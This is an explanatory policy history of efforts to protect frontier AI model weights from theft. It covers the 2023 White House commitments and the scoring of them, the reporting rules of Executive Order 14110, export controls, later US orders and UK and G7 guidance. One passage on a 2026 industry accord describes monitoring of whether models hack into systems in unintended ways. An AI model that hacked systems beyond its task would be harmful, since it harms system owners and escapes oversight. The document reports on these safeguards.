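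In January 2023, 80,000 Hours published a new review of security careers, Bloomfield (2023), in *80,000 Hours career review*. It opened with the fake email that let Russian hackers into the account of Hillary Clinton's campaign chair in 2016. In April the organisation added information security to its priority career paths, ranking it among the most valuable it had studied. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* gave the theft of a powerful AI model as one reason, along with the theft of instructions for making a dangerous virus. AI companies had often told 80,000 Hours that security jobs were important and hard to fill. The career was also a low-risk choice for individuals, because the US government expected the number of information security analysts to grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. 80,000 Hours now has an *AI security* profile, which also covers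 attackers who tamper with a model to give it secret loyalties.

Most of these people belonged to or wrote for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Karnofsky thought the movement had "kind of screwed up" by not emphasising security more. He imagined a world in which it had spent ten years warning about the theft of AI, with many concerned people on companies' security teams and only a few working on alignment. He wasn't sure whether that world would be better than the real one, but he thought a more even balance between security and alignment probably would have been.

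### Who took the jobs

The objection Karnofsky heard most was that AI companies could just hire the best existing security experts. He answered that anyone who had tried to hire them knew how hard it was. He thought AI might eventually become important enough for companies to get all the people they wanted, but that in 2023 they were still far from that point. He also warned that even with a good team, a company needs years to build the habits and systems that make it secure.

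Anthropic seems to have recruited from both groups. In 2022, according to Ladish, its security team was himself and Ben Mann, both part-time, though DasSarma was also responsible for security alongside her work on the company's computing systems. She said that year that Anthropic could easily hire another four or five people for her kind of work. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen members, expected to double soon, and was led by Jason Clinton, who had long experience at Google. The team grew faster than Karnofsky's remarks would have suggested, which supports the view that a rich enough company can hire conventional experts. It doesn't show that such hiring was possible in 2018, before Anthropic existed, or that a small nonprofit could ever do it.

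Ladish left Anthropic in 2022. AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024) introduces him as the director of Palisade Research, which studies how people could use AI for hacking and other attacks. Karnofsky joined Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* records.

It's hard to tell how many people changed careers because of the essays. DasSarma had read about AI safety in high school but got her job at Anthropic through a friend. The reader at Google is the best example, though it's unclear what that person did after the rotation. Ladish did notice a lot more interest by 2024, with about 100 people attending an event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

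In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser had estimated that there were jobs for about 3 to 15 security experts focused on catastrophic risk, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that the number would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least plausible that it would exceed 75 if AGI projects grew and attacks on them became much more frequent and sophisticated. Some people they had talked to doubted that there would be many valuable jobs of this kind even over two decades.

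Less than five years later, Anthropic's team alone had probably passed 25 people and was on course to approach or pass 75. The comparison is imperfect because the forecasts covered only experts whose jobs focused on catastrophic risk, and much of a company's security work is more routine. But Ladish's figures cover only one company and are nearly three years old, and Anthropic's spending has since grown enormously. Demand has very likely passed the highest number Zabel and Muehlhauser mentioned. They had expected a small field of specialists motivated by reducing catastrophic risk, but much of the hiring came from companies that also had a lot of money to lose.

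## The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect the weights of their most advanced models. Until then, most people who wrote about stolen AI were those who feared a catastrophe. The weight security commitment was three sentences long, and the companies did not agree to any outside check on whether they kept it.

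### Warnings and briefings

In April 2023, Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, told a House subcommittee that his staff had been urging American companies to secure their AI because it "will be a target of our adversaries". The headline of Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups* (2023) mentioned China, though Nakasone hadn't named a country. At the same hearing, Representative Jeff Jackson suggested that the latest advances might be only an incremental gain for the United States but could help countries far behind catch up quickly. Ronald Moultrie, the Pentagon's intelligence chief, preferred to answer in a closed session.

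At the end of that month, executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies met privately with Anne Neuberger, the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. According to FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting*, they discussed cybersecurity risks, and Neuberger asked them to mark AI-generated content, be more open about their training data and share what they learned about safety. The article doesn't mention theft.

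On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The White House's summary (2023) lists three main topics: openness about AI systems, ways to test them, and protecting them from "malicious actors and attacks". According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies then asked for a further meeting on cybersecurity threats, which the administration hosted. On this subject, at least, the companies were willing to work with the government.

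Neuberger described what was probably the same meeting in CyberScoop's interview *Deputy National Security Advisor Anne Neuberger on addressing the security threats*, from around the start of June. The White House had given "key firms" classified briefings on cybersecurity, followed by detailed discussions of good practice and insider threats, and had offered them continuing help. Neuberger didn't reveal what was in the briefings, so it isn't clear whether officials had evidence of attempts to steal models or were warning about future ones.

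Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, also gave a public warning on 21 June. He argued that China had used stolen intellectual property and subsidies to build up its makers of wireless networks, and would repeat this "playbook" in cloud computing, AI and every other strategic technology if other countries let it. Bloomberg's *US Warns of China’s IP-Theft ‘Playbook’ for AI, Advanced Tech* (2023) noted that China has repeatedly denied these accusations.

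*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a GovAI post that Ee and O'Brien wrote soon after the July announcement, linked the promise about weights to all three officials. They read Nakasone and Fick as warning that adversaries such as China might steal leading companies' models. That reading is reasonable, though both men had spoken more broadly, about intellectual property and technology, and neither mentioned weights in the remarks reporters quoted. Theft was also one worry among many that spring. Fick's most pressing worry in the same talk was disinformation, according to The Record's *State Dept cyber ambassador calls for new AI regulations*. When CyberScoop asked Neuberger for her top security concerns, she listed malware, deepfakes, targeted phishing and biological weapons. It remains unclear who proposed giving weights a separate commitment.

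The warnings may also have been early. In testimony to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) said that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were now growing, partly because the best models had begun to offer a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. If that is right, officials in 2023 were mostly warning about models that did not exist yet. This doesn't make the warnings a mistake, since good security can take years to build.

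### What the companies promised

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their other commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and helping people to recognise AI-generated images and sound. The commitment about weights is third in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which contains the full text.

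First, the companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business", especially when guarding against hackers and insiders. Weights count as unreleased if they are unpublished, even if millions of people use the model through a website. The clause sets a commercial standard, so a company that protects its other secrets poorly could arguably keep this part of the promise by protecting its weights no better. Karnofsky had asked for more than a commercial standard in February.

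The companies would also give access to the weights only to people "whose job function requires it". In Nevo's made-up example of an insider leak, cutting the number of people with access from 50 to ten would raise the chance of no leak from about 36% to about 82%. But each company decides which jobs require access, and the commitment sets no maximum number of people who can have it.

The companies also promised a "robust insider threat detection program", a system for noticing when employees may be stealing secrets or helping someone else steal them. The program had to be consistent with the protection each company gave its most valuable trade secrets, so the standard again depended on the company's own practices. Detection has to be fast to be of much use, because a thief with a good connection may need only minutes to copy the weights.

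Finally, the companies would store and work with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment" to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". Including work with the weights is important because securing a stored copy doesn't protect the copies that engineers train and that servers run for customers. "Unsanctioned release" would cover theft by spies as well as a leak like that of Meta's LLaMA a few months earlier. The companies did not define "appropriately secure".

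The commitments also did not settle when a company should release a model's weights. In its summary, the White House wrote that companies should release weights "only when intended" and after considering the security risks. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that nobody had explained how a company should make that decision. Meta had already published some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signatories were more reluctant to do so. Under this commitment, Meta could guard a model's weights closely before release and then publish them.

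### Which models counted

The July commitments applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They listed GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of models at or below that frontier. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that this excluded any model only as capable as GPT-4. Read literally, OpenAI's promise to protect model weights did not cover GPT-4 itself, then the best model on the market.

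The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the commitment covers nearly every leading model the seven companies have trained since. If the frontier moves with the industry, a company slightly behind its best competitor has promised nothing about its own best model, even though thieves might still want it.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) kept the same wording on weights but now applied it to models more powerful than the signatory's most advanced existing model. The change was sensible because a company such as Adobe was unlikely to train anything stronger than GPT-4, so it would have promised very little under the July definition.

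Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

Officials meanwhile continued their warnings. On 28 September 2023, Nakasone announced that the NSA was starting a centre for AI security, which would help companies counter threats to their intellectual property. *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (Associated Press, 2023) reported his view that Americans should not take their lead in AI for granted. He was more explicit about theft than he had been in April. Defense One (2023) quoted him as saying that foreign actors must not be able to "steal America's innovative AI capabilities".

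### Nothing to measure or enforce

Unlike most of Yudkowsky's security grades, the White House commitment did not specify an attacker that a company should be able to stop. It also had no minimum spending, no list of required measures and no deadline for building the insider threat programme, so the only clear way for a company to fail it was to do nothing.

The companies also did not agree to report on their progress, let inspectors in or tell the government if someone stole their weights. This was partly a choice about which subjects to report on, because in the sixth commitment they did promise to publish reports on the abilities and limitations of major new models. There was no penalty for breaking any of the eight commitments. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) noted the broad wording and the lack of enforcement, but still described the agreement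 as the administration's most serious step yet towards regulating AI.

The administration described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text doesn't specify whose regulations would count. A White House official told reporters that some of the commitments would change what the companies were already doing, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. It is hard to tell whether the commitment to protect weights was one of these, since companies already had commercial reasons to protect their models.

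### Scoring the promises

A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called the companies' adherence "patchy". The most thorough assessment was *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

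Two of the researchers scored every case independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

Weight security had three indicators: measures that specifically protected weights, an insider threat programme that covered the company's AI, and access limited to people who needed it. Wang and colleagues give two different averages for this commitment, 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which they did not consider a frontier developer. They therefore gave it all three points by default in their detailed scores, but their text lists it among 11 companies with zero. The 16 companies earned 11 of 48 possible points (22.9%) with those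 default points and 8 (17%) without them.

It seems fairest to leave Palantir out. The remaining 15 companies earned 8 of 45 points, about 18%, and ten of them earned none. Weight security was the lowest-scoring of the eight commitments however one counts. These are the five companies that earned points with evidence:

| Company | Measures specific to weights | Insider threat programme | Access limited by job |
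| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |

All five had signed the commitments in July 2023. No company that joined later earned any points for weight security based on its own evidence.

The comparison with the overall average of 53% needs some care, because default points raised it too. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, which raised the average for that commitment to 92%.

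Wang and colleagues were also strict about what counted as evidence on weights. They gave no credit for general good practice in cybersecurity. Anthropic did not get the point for limited access because its policy described tools for managing access without stating that these tools restricted who could reach the weights. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to other businesses, but it got no point because there was no evidence that it used such a programme to protect its own AI.

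Some of the zeros are not evidence of a broken promise. Wang and colleagues judged each company by its flagship model, and for Meta, IBM and Stability AI these were the open-weight models Llama 3.3, Granite 3.0 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Limiting which employees can access a model's weights makes little sense when anyone can download them. The commitment did apply to sufficiently powerful open-weight models before their release, but only for a limited time. Wang and colleagues also thought it made little sense to ask for better weight security from companies that mostly don't develop models, and recommended that future commitments fit each company's role.

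### What silence means

Other companies kept valuable weights private but published little about protecting them. Google, for example, earned one point out of three. The companies had promised to protect weights, but not to describe how. Wang and colleagues accept that some may have met the commitment without publishing any evidence, and that complete openness about weight security could undermine that security. Details such as which machines hold the weights, who can read them and what sets off an alarm could help an attacker.

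These are good reasons to withhold details, but much weaker reasons to hide the existence of an insider threat programme. A thief would learn almost nothing from knowing that one exists, and might even be deterred. Wang and colleagues point out that each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without becoming less secure. This is fairly convincing for protective measures and limited access, where they found four and three examples respectively, but for insider threat programmes the only example is Anthropic, apart from Palantir, which received its point by default.

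A company's silence about insider threats is stronger evidence that it has no programme to counter them if companies with programmes usually disclose them. Suppose there is an even chance that a company has no programme, and that companies without one never claim to have it. If 80% of companies with a programme keep quiet about it, silence raises the chance that there is no programme only from 50% to about 56%. If just 20% keep quiet, it rises to about 83%. Nobody knows the real percentage. Only one of the 15 companies disclosed a programme, and it is hard to believe that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had none, so the 80% figure is probably closer to the truth for the largest companies. Silence from smaller companies is more plausibly explained by their not having a programme.

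Disclosure doesn't prove good security either. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* recalls that in 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its AI systems' design. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Both companies were among the five that earned points. As The Cipher Brief describes them, neither case involved weights, so neither shows that a company broke the third commitment. But someone who could reach a model's design might also have been close to reaching its weights.

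Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state exactly what a company must do and what evidence would be enough to show it had done so, and that companies publish a progress report, perhaps six months after signing. For weight security, a confidential inspection would probably work better than a detailed public report, because an inspector could examine the defences and publish only a general verdict. Either way, it would help to know what a company had changed since signing, because Wang and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether the commitments had led companies to do anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

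## Reporting on weights under the 2023 US executive order, and what followed

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, about three months after the first companies promised the White House that they would protect their weights. One provision directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report how they were protecting the weights. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and his administration has since relied mostly on voluntary arrangements.

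### What section 4.2 required

Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed that it intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. A developer's safeguards against such uses did not exempt a model, and a thief could remove them.

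Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report their training plans, including how they kept attackers from interfering with training. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Finally, they had to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect" them.

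Ownership and possession can differ. A developer may own weights that are stored on a cloud company's servers, or may give a copy to a customer, as Mistral did before the Miqu leak. Officials would therefore have learned from a full answer how many organisations held the weights. The clause didn't mention insider threats, which the companies had promised in July to detect.

The order required disclosure but set no minimum level of protection. A company would have complied even if it truthfully reported that a competent criminal could copy its weights. The clause also did not mention theft, though the duty to report who possessed the weights might have covered a theft if the company had noticed it.

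Even so, this went further than the July commitments. Officials could now compare companies' defences in confidence and see which were weakest.

### Which models counted

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

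A developer with 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second. Training a model at that rate would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 145 days. The same chips would pass the biological threshold in three and a half hours, and 200 of them would pass it in about two weeks. The lower threshold could therefore have affected much smaller organisations.

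Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the cluster's theoretical maximum reached 10^20 operations a second. Chips in use run well below their maximum. If each chip in the example had a maximum of 10^15 operations a second, the cluster would reach only a fifth of the threshold. The developer would then have had to report the training run but not the cluster.

Almost a year after the order, Commerce acknowledged in the Federal Register (2024) that the main threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Like the July commitments, the order applied mostly to the next generation of models. But its numerical threshold was much easier to apply than the commitments' phrase "current industry frontier".

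The reporting threshold of 10^26 operations measures how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. If algorithms keep improving as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, after two years a developer could match a 10^26 model with an eighth of the operations, without having to report it. Biden told the Commerce Department to update the reporting conditions regularly, but this would have helped only if the updates had kept up with the improvements in algorithms.

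### A law from the Korean War

Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act for the authority to demand this information. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to ensure industry could supply the armed forces. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". It also allows officials to inspect premises and take sworn testimony, so Commerce arguably could have inspected a company's defences, but Biden's order used only the power to require reports.

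The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, had to explain how model weights related to national defence. It argued that makers of military equipment and security software would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know which were secure enough to use. BIS also wanted to know whether safeguards were adequate to prevent "theft or misuse" by foreign adversaries and others.

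BIS had previously used section 705 mostly for one-off studies of industries that mattered to defence, including one on artificial intelligence in 1994 (Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Institute for Law & AI). It had not used the section to impose an indefinite reporting duty before.

### The first survey

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing or planning such models. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described the survey at Stanford University as a way to learn about every new large language model and review "the safety data". On 29 January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) also stressed the results of safety tests.

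By October, companies had told the Commerce Department about their tests, training plans and computing clusters, according to its *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). None of these announcements mentioned the protection of weights, although the survey very likely covered it, because BIS later wrote that it had collected information in response to all of section 4.2(a).

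The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing the companies' answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the companies reported or whether any of them improved its security as a result.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

In September 2024, BIS proposed making the survey quarterly. A company would have to report any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions for the company to answer within 30 days, and could send follow-up questions to be answered within a week. A company that stopped doing such work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

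The questions had to cover who owned and held the weights and how the company protected them, and BIS could also ask about other matters of safety or national security. Bullock thought this flexibility, together with possible civil and criminal penalties, might make the proposal the most significant American AI regulation so far, although companies would have to do little more than answer emails. BIS would gain experience in judging the answers, which it would need if Congress wanted stricter rules. The proposal still set no minimum standard for protecting weights.

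BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, calculated that this was about 333 hours each and replied that the real burden would be considerably greater. It asked for reports once or twice a year instead. But 333 hours is about eight weeks' work for one person. Even if BIS had underestimated the work several times over, any company with the money for 10^26 operations could also pay for the reporting.

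SIIA's worry about the security of the companies' answers was more serious. BIS planned to receive the quarterly notices by email and had not settled how it would collect and store the detailed answers. Hackers had recently broken into other government systems. A file describing how all the leading American companies protected their weights would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, so the rule could have made theft easier even though it was meant partly to prevent it. SIIA suggested keeping the answers on an isolated system with strict limits on access, and collecting no more than the government needed. BIS itself had called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, which suggests that it could have solved this problem without abandoning the rule.

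The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, opposed the reporting requirement altogether. It argued that the Defense Production Act was meant for emergencies and that AI was not an emergency. Several prominent Republicans had made similar criticisms of Biden's order. President George H. W. Bush had also objected, in 1992, to collecting this kind of industrial information in peacetime.

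Bullock accepted that people could reasonably dislike using the act this way but thought a legal challenge would be weak. Congress had broadened "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties had used the act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying natural gas to California during its 2000–2001 energy crisis.

The companies that might have sued didn't object to mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, secure handling of the information and more time to answer. OpenAI wanted standard questions and limits on how the government could use the answers. Others thought the proposal was too weak. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Chaudhry (2024) said BIS should also register large collections of chips and give AI companies'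 employees a confidential way to report problems. An employee might be the only person willing to tell the government that a company's description of its security was wrong.

Bullock expected some version of the rule to survive unless the next administration scrapped it.

### Revocation

BIS had not finalised the rule when Trump took office. On his first day, he revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including Order 14110 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The document's explanation covers diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and regulation, but doesn't mention AI. Trump also told officials to review all government actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

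Revoking the order ended the instruction to collect reports on weights just under a year after the survey went out. The duty was easy to create and remove because it rested only on an executive order. It ended because a president no longer wanted it. Neither a court nor Congress had decided that it was unlawful, and the Defense Production Act did not change.

### Licences to export weights

A week before Biden left office, his administration had also made weights subject to export control through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule mainly limited which countries could buy advanced chips, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls its restrictions on exporting model weights the first of their kind. A company would need a licence to send certain weights abroad, with exceptions for some destinations and users. The rule used the same threshold of 10^26 operations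 as the 2023 order, and its official summary in the Federal Register limits the control to "closed-weight" models, those whose developers have not published the weights.

The licence requirement was meant to influence where companies chose to store their weights, since a copy in a poorly guarded foreign data centre is easier to steal. It could not stop theft directly, because a spy who copies a file doesn't apply for a licence. Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that BIS set security conditions for storing advanced models in places where the risk of diversion was higher. For copies kept in those places, the government would require certain protections rather than just ask companies how they protected their weights. The rule set no comparable requirements for weights that stayed in the United States, where the leading American companies are based.

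BIS also worried about models trained in the United States for foreign owners. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud companies that helping a foreign customer train a controlled model created a substantial risk of an illegal export, because the customer could easily send the digital weights to its own country. A cloud company that ignored the risk might share legal responsibility for the export.

Companies never had to comply with the requirements, which were due to start on 15 May 2025, because the Commerce Department announced two days earlier that it would not enforce them. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) presents the decision as a way to avoid stifling American companies.

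Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not repeal it. At the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the announcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. Because the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force and the government has five years to bring a case, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies that exported weights to keep checking whether the rule covered them.

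In March 2026, the administration withdrew a draft global rule on chip exports, according to Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*. In mid-November, BIS released a different rule, which restricts the use of advanced chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The new rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It was due to take effect on publication, which was on 19 November according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rescission should remove the licence requirement for weights, which the government had never enforced.

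Commerce had meanwhile found another way to apply export controls to AI models. On 12 June 2026, it sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring licences before any foreigner could use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, published later that summer. The letter restricted who could use the models on Anthropic's machines but did not specify how Anthropic should protect the weights from theft. It also showed how quickly the government could act when a model alarmed it.

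### Spies, data centres and the AI Action Plan

Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, from October 2024, dealt with theft more directly. It made foreign operations against American AI companies a high priority for intelligence agencies, and told the government to give developers timely warnings to help them protect their technology. The warnings would have continued the classified briefings of 2023, with the government giving information to companies as well as collecting it. In January 2025, Trump ordered a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda.

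On 14 January 2025, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for large AI data centres. Developers that built there would have to follow standards for cybersecurity, physical security and the security of their suppliers, and the order named model weights among the property to protect. These requirements did not cover data centres built on private land. Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and replaced it with one that focused on faster permits.

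On the same day, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which shows that Trump's administration was still interested in security. The plan told defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to work with leading developers to protect AI innovations from hackers and insiders. It also called for technical standards for high-security military and intelligence data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Companies could presumably adopt these standards too. The plan favoured cooperation and did not bring back the duty to report.

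### Voluntary testing and the accord of September 2026

The administration became more worried about powerful models in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order bars using its testing framework to require licences for new models.

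Weights are relevant to this order because testing an unreleased model can give more people access to it. The government's access is subject to cybersecurity and "insider-risk" protections, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. That is a better start than asking companies to email sensitive notices, but Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes that the order left the specific safeguards for weights to be worked out later.

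Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) noted that officials had until 1 August to design the framework. They finished it that month, but the White House had still not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not judge how well it protected weights during testing. Even strong protections during government access would not necessarily improve a company's own security for the rest of the year.

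On 29 September, Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including whether the models hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them independently, and a committee of the company's board will oversee the results.

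None of the four layers mentions weights or theft. They are meant to protect the public from a model that misbehaves. They could also help a little against theft, because a company that watches its systems closely for unusual behaviour by a model may also notice an intruder. An auditor could examine weight security if the company asked, but the layers don't require it. Companies had promised in 2023 to protect weights without accepting any outside check, and the outside checks they accepted in 2026 were on other things.

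The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, described it as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each company grading only its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. The accord allows that its measures may become law, so Congress or the administration could still add weight security.

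As of early December 2026, no presidential order or Commerce Department rule appears to require American developers in general to report how they protect their weights or to meet a minimum standard for protecting them. Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not cancel the promises that companies made in 2023, because those promises were never part of the order. But officials no longer have the survey that would have let them check whether companies were keeping those promises.

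## The UK safety policies and the Seoul commitments

In autumn 2023, the British government asked developers to describe their safety policies in public, while American officials were preparing to collect confidential reports on how developers protected their weights. The White House wording of July 2023 soon spread to other countries. By May 2024, companies from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates had promised to protect unreleased weights and had accepted a deadline for explaining how they would manage severe risks.

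### What Britain asked for

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Beforehand, the government asked leading developers to publish their policies in nine areas. To help readers judge the answers, it also published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a paper that collected ideas from companies, academics and civil society. Six of the nine areas matched promises that many of the companies had made in July. One of these was "Security controls including securing model weights", for which the paper listed eight practices:

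1. Protect the whole AI system, including its infrastructure and suppliers, and test the defences.
2. Work out which assets matter, including training data and model weights, and protect them.
3. Keep developers and senior managers up to date on threats.
4. Plan how to respond to an attack and train the people who will respond.
5. Monitor the system for changes in behaviour that might reveal an attack.
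6. Help customers use the system securely, for example with safe default settings.
7. Manage physical, personnel and cyber risks together.
8. Reduce the insider threat through screening suited to each person's role, monitoring and board-level responsibility.

Most of this is ordinary good practice, and the security section mentions weights only in its title and second item. Some of the advice wouldn't help much against theft. For example, companies should be able to return a system to a known safe state after an attack, which helps if someone has tampered with a model but not if they have stolen a copy. Other advice is more specific than the White House commitment. Companies should hold suppliers to their own security standards and screen temporary and contract workers as well as permanent staff. They should also log the questions users put to a model, because some attacks depend on asking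 many of them.

The paper's section on "responsible capability scaling" mattered more for weight security. It suggested that a company decide in advance which risks would trigger stronger protections, and prepare to pause if those protections weren't ready. One reason was that a dangerous model could cause harm even if the company never released it, because someone could steal or leak it. The section therefore suggested assessing the risks before training as well as before release.

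The paper also defined frontier AI more broadly than the July commitments had. It included models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, so GPT-4 counted. But the government stressed that it was not "suggesting or mandating" any particular combination of policies.

### Six answers that were hard to compare

Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published policies before the summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

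Anthropic answered the security question in three short paragraphs. It called the security of frontier models a "critical priority" and referred readers to a July 2023 blog post for the details. In that post, Anthropic recommended two-party control, under which nobody can reach a critical system without a second person's approval. This would help against an insider acting alone. Google DeepMind's answer relied on Google's Secure AI Framework, which is general guidance on protecting AI systems. Meta had fewer weights to protect because it had published those of its Llama 2 models that July.

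Companies published documents in response to the request, but they didn't have to answer the same detailed questions, so readers couldn't tell, for example, which company let the fewest people read its weights.

Nate Soares of MIRI ranked the six companies' policies across all nine areas. He put Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and thought none of the policies was close to adequate. Because the ranking covers every area, it is weak evidence about security in particular. Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments is more useful here. By their count, Google and Meta still hadn't published any measures specific to weights more than a year after Britain had named weights in the title of its question.

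### From the G7 to Seoul

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order, G7 leaders published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. One of its eleven actions is to invest in "physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", as National Law Review reported. These "may include securing model weights and algorithms, servers and datasets", as quoted by VentureBeat. The code also repeats parts of the White House text, including the "appropriately secure environment" for storing and working with weights.

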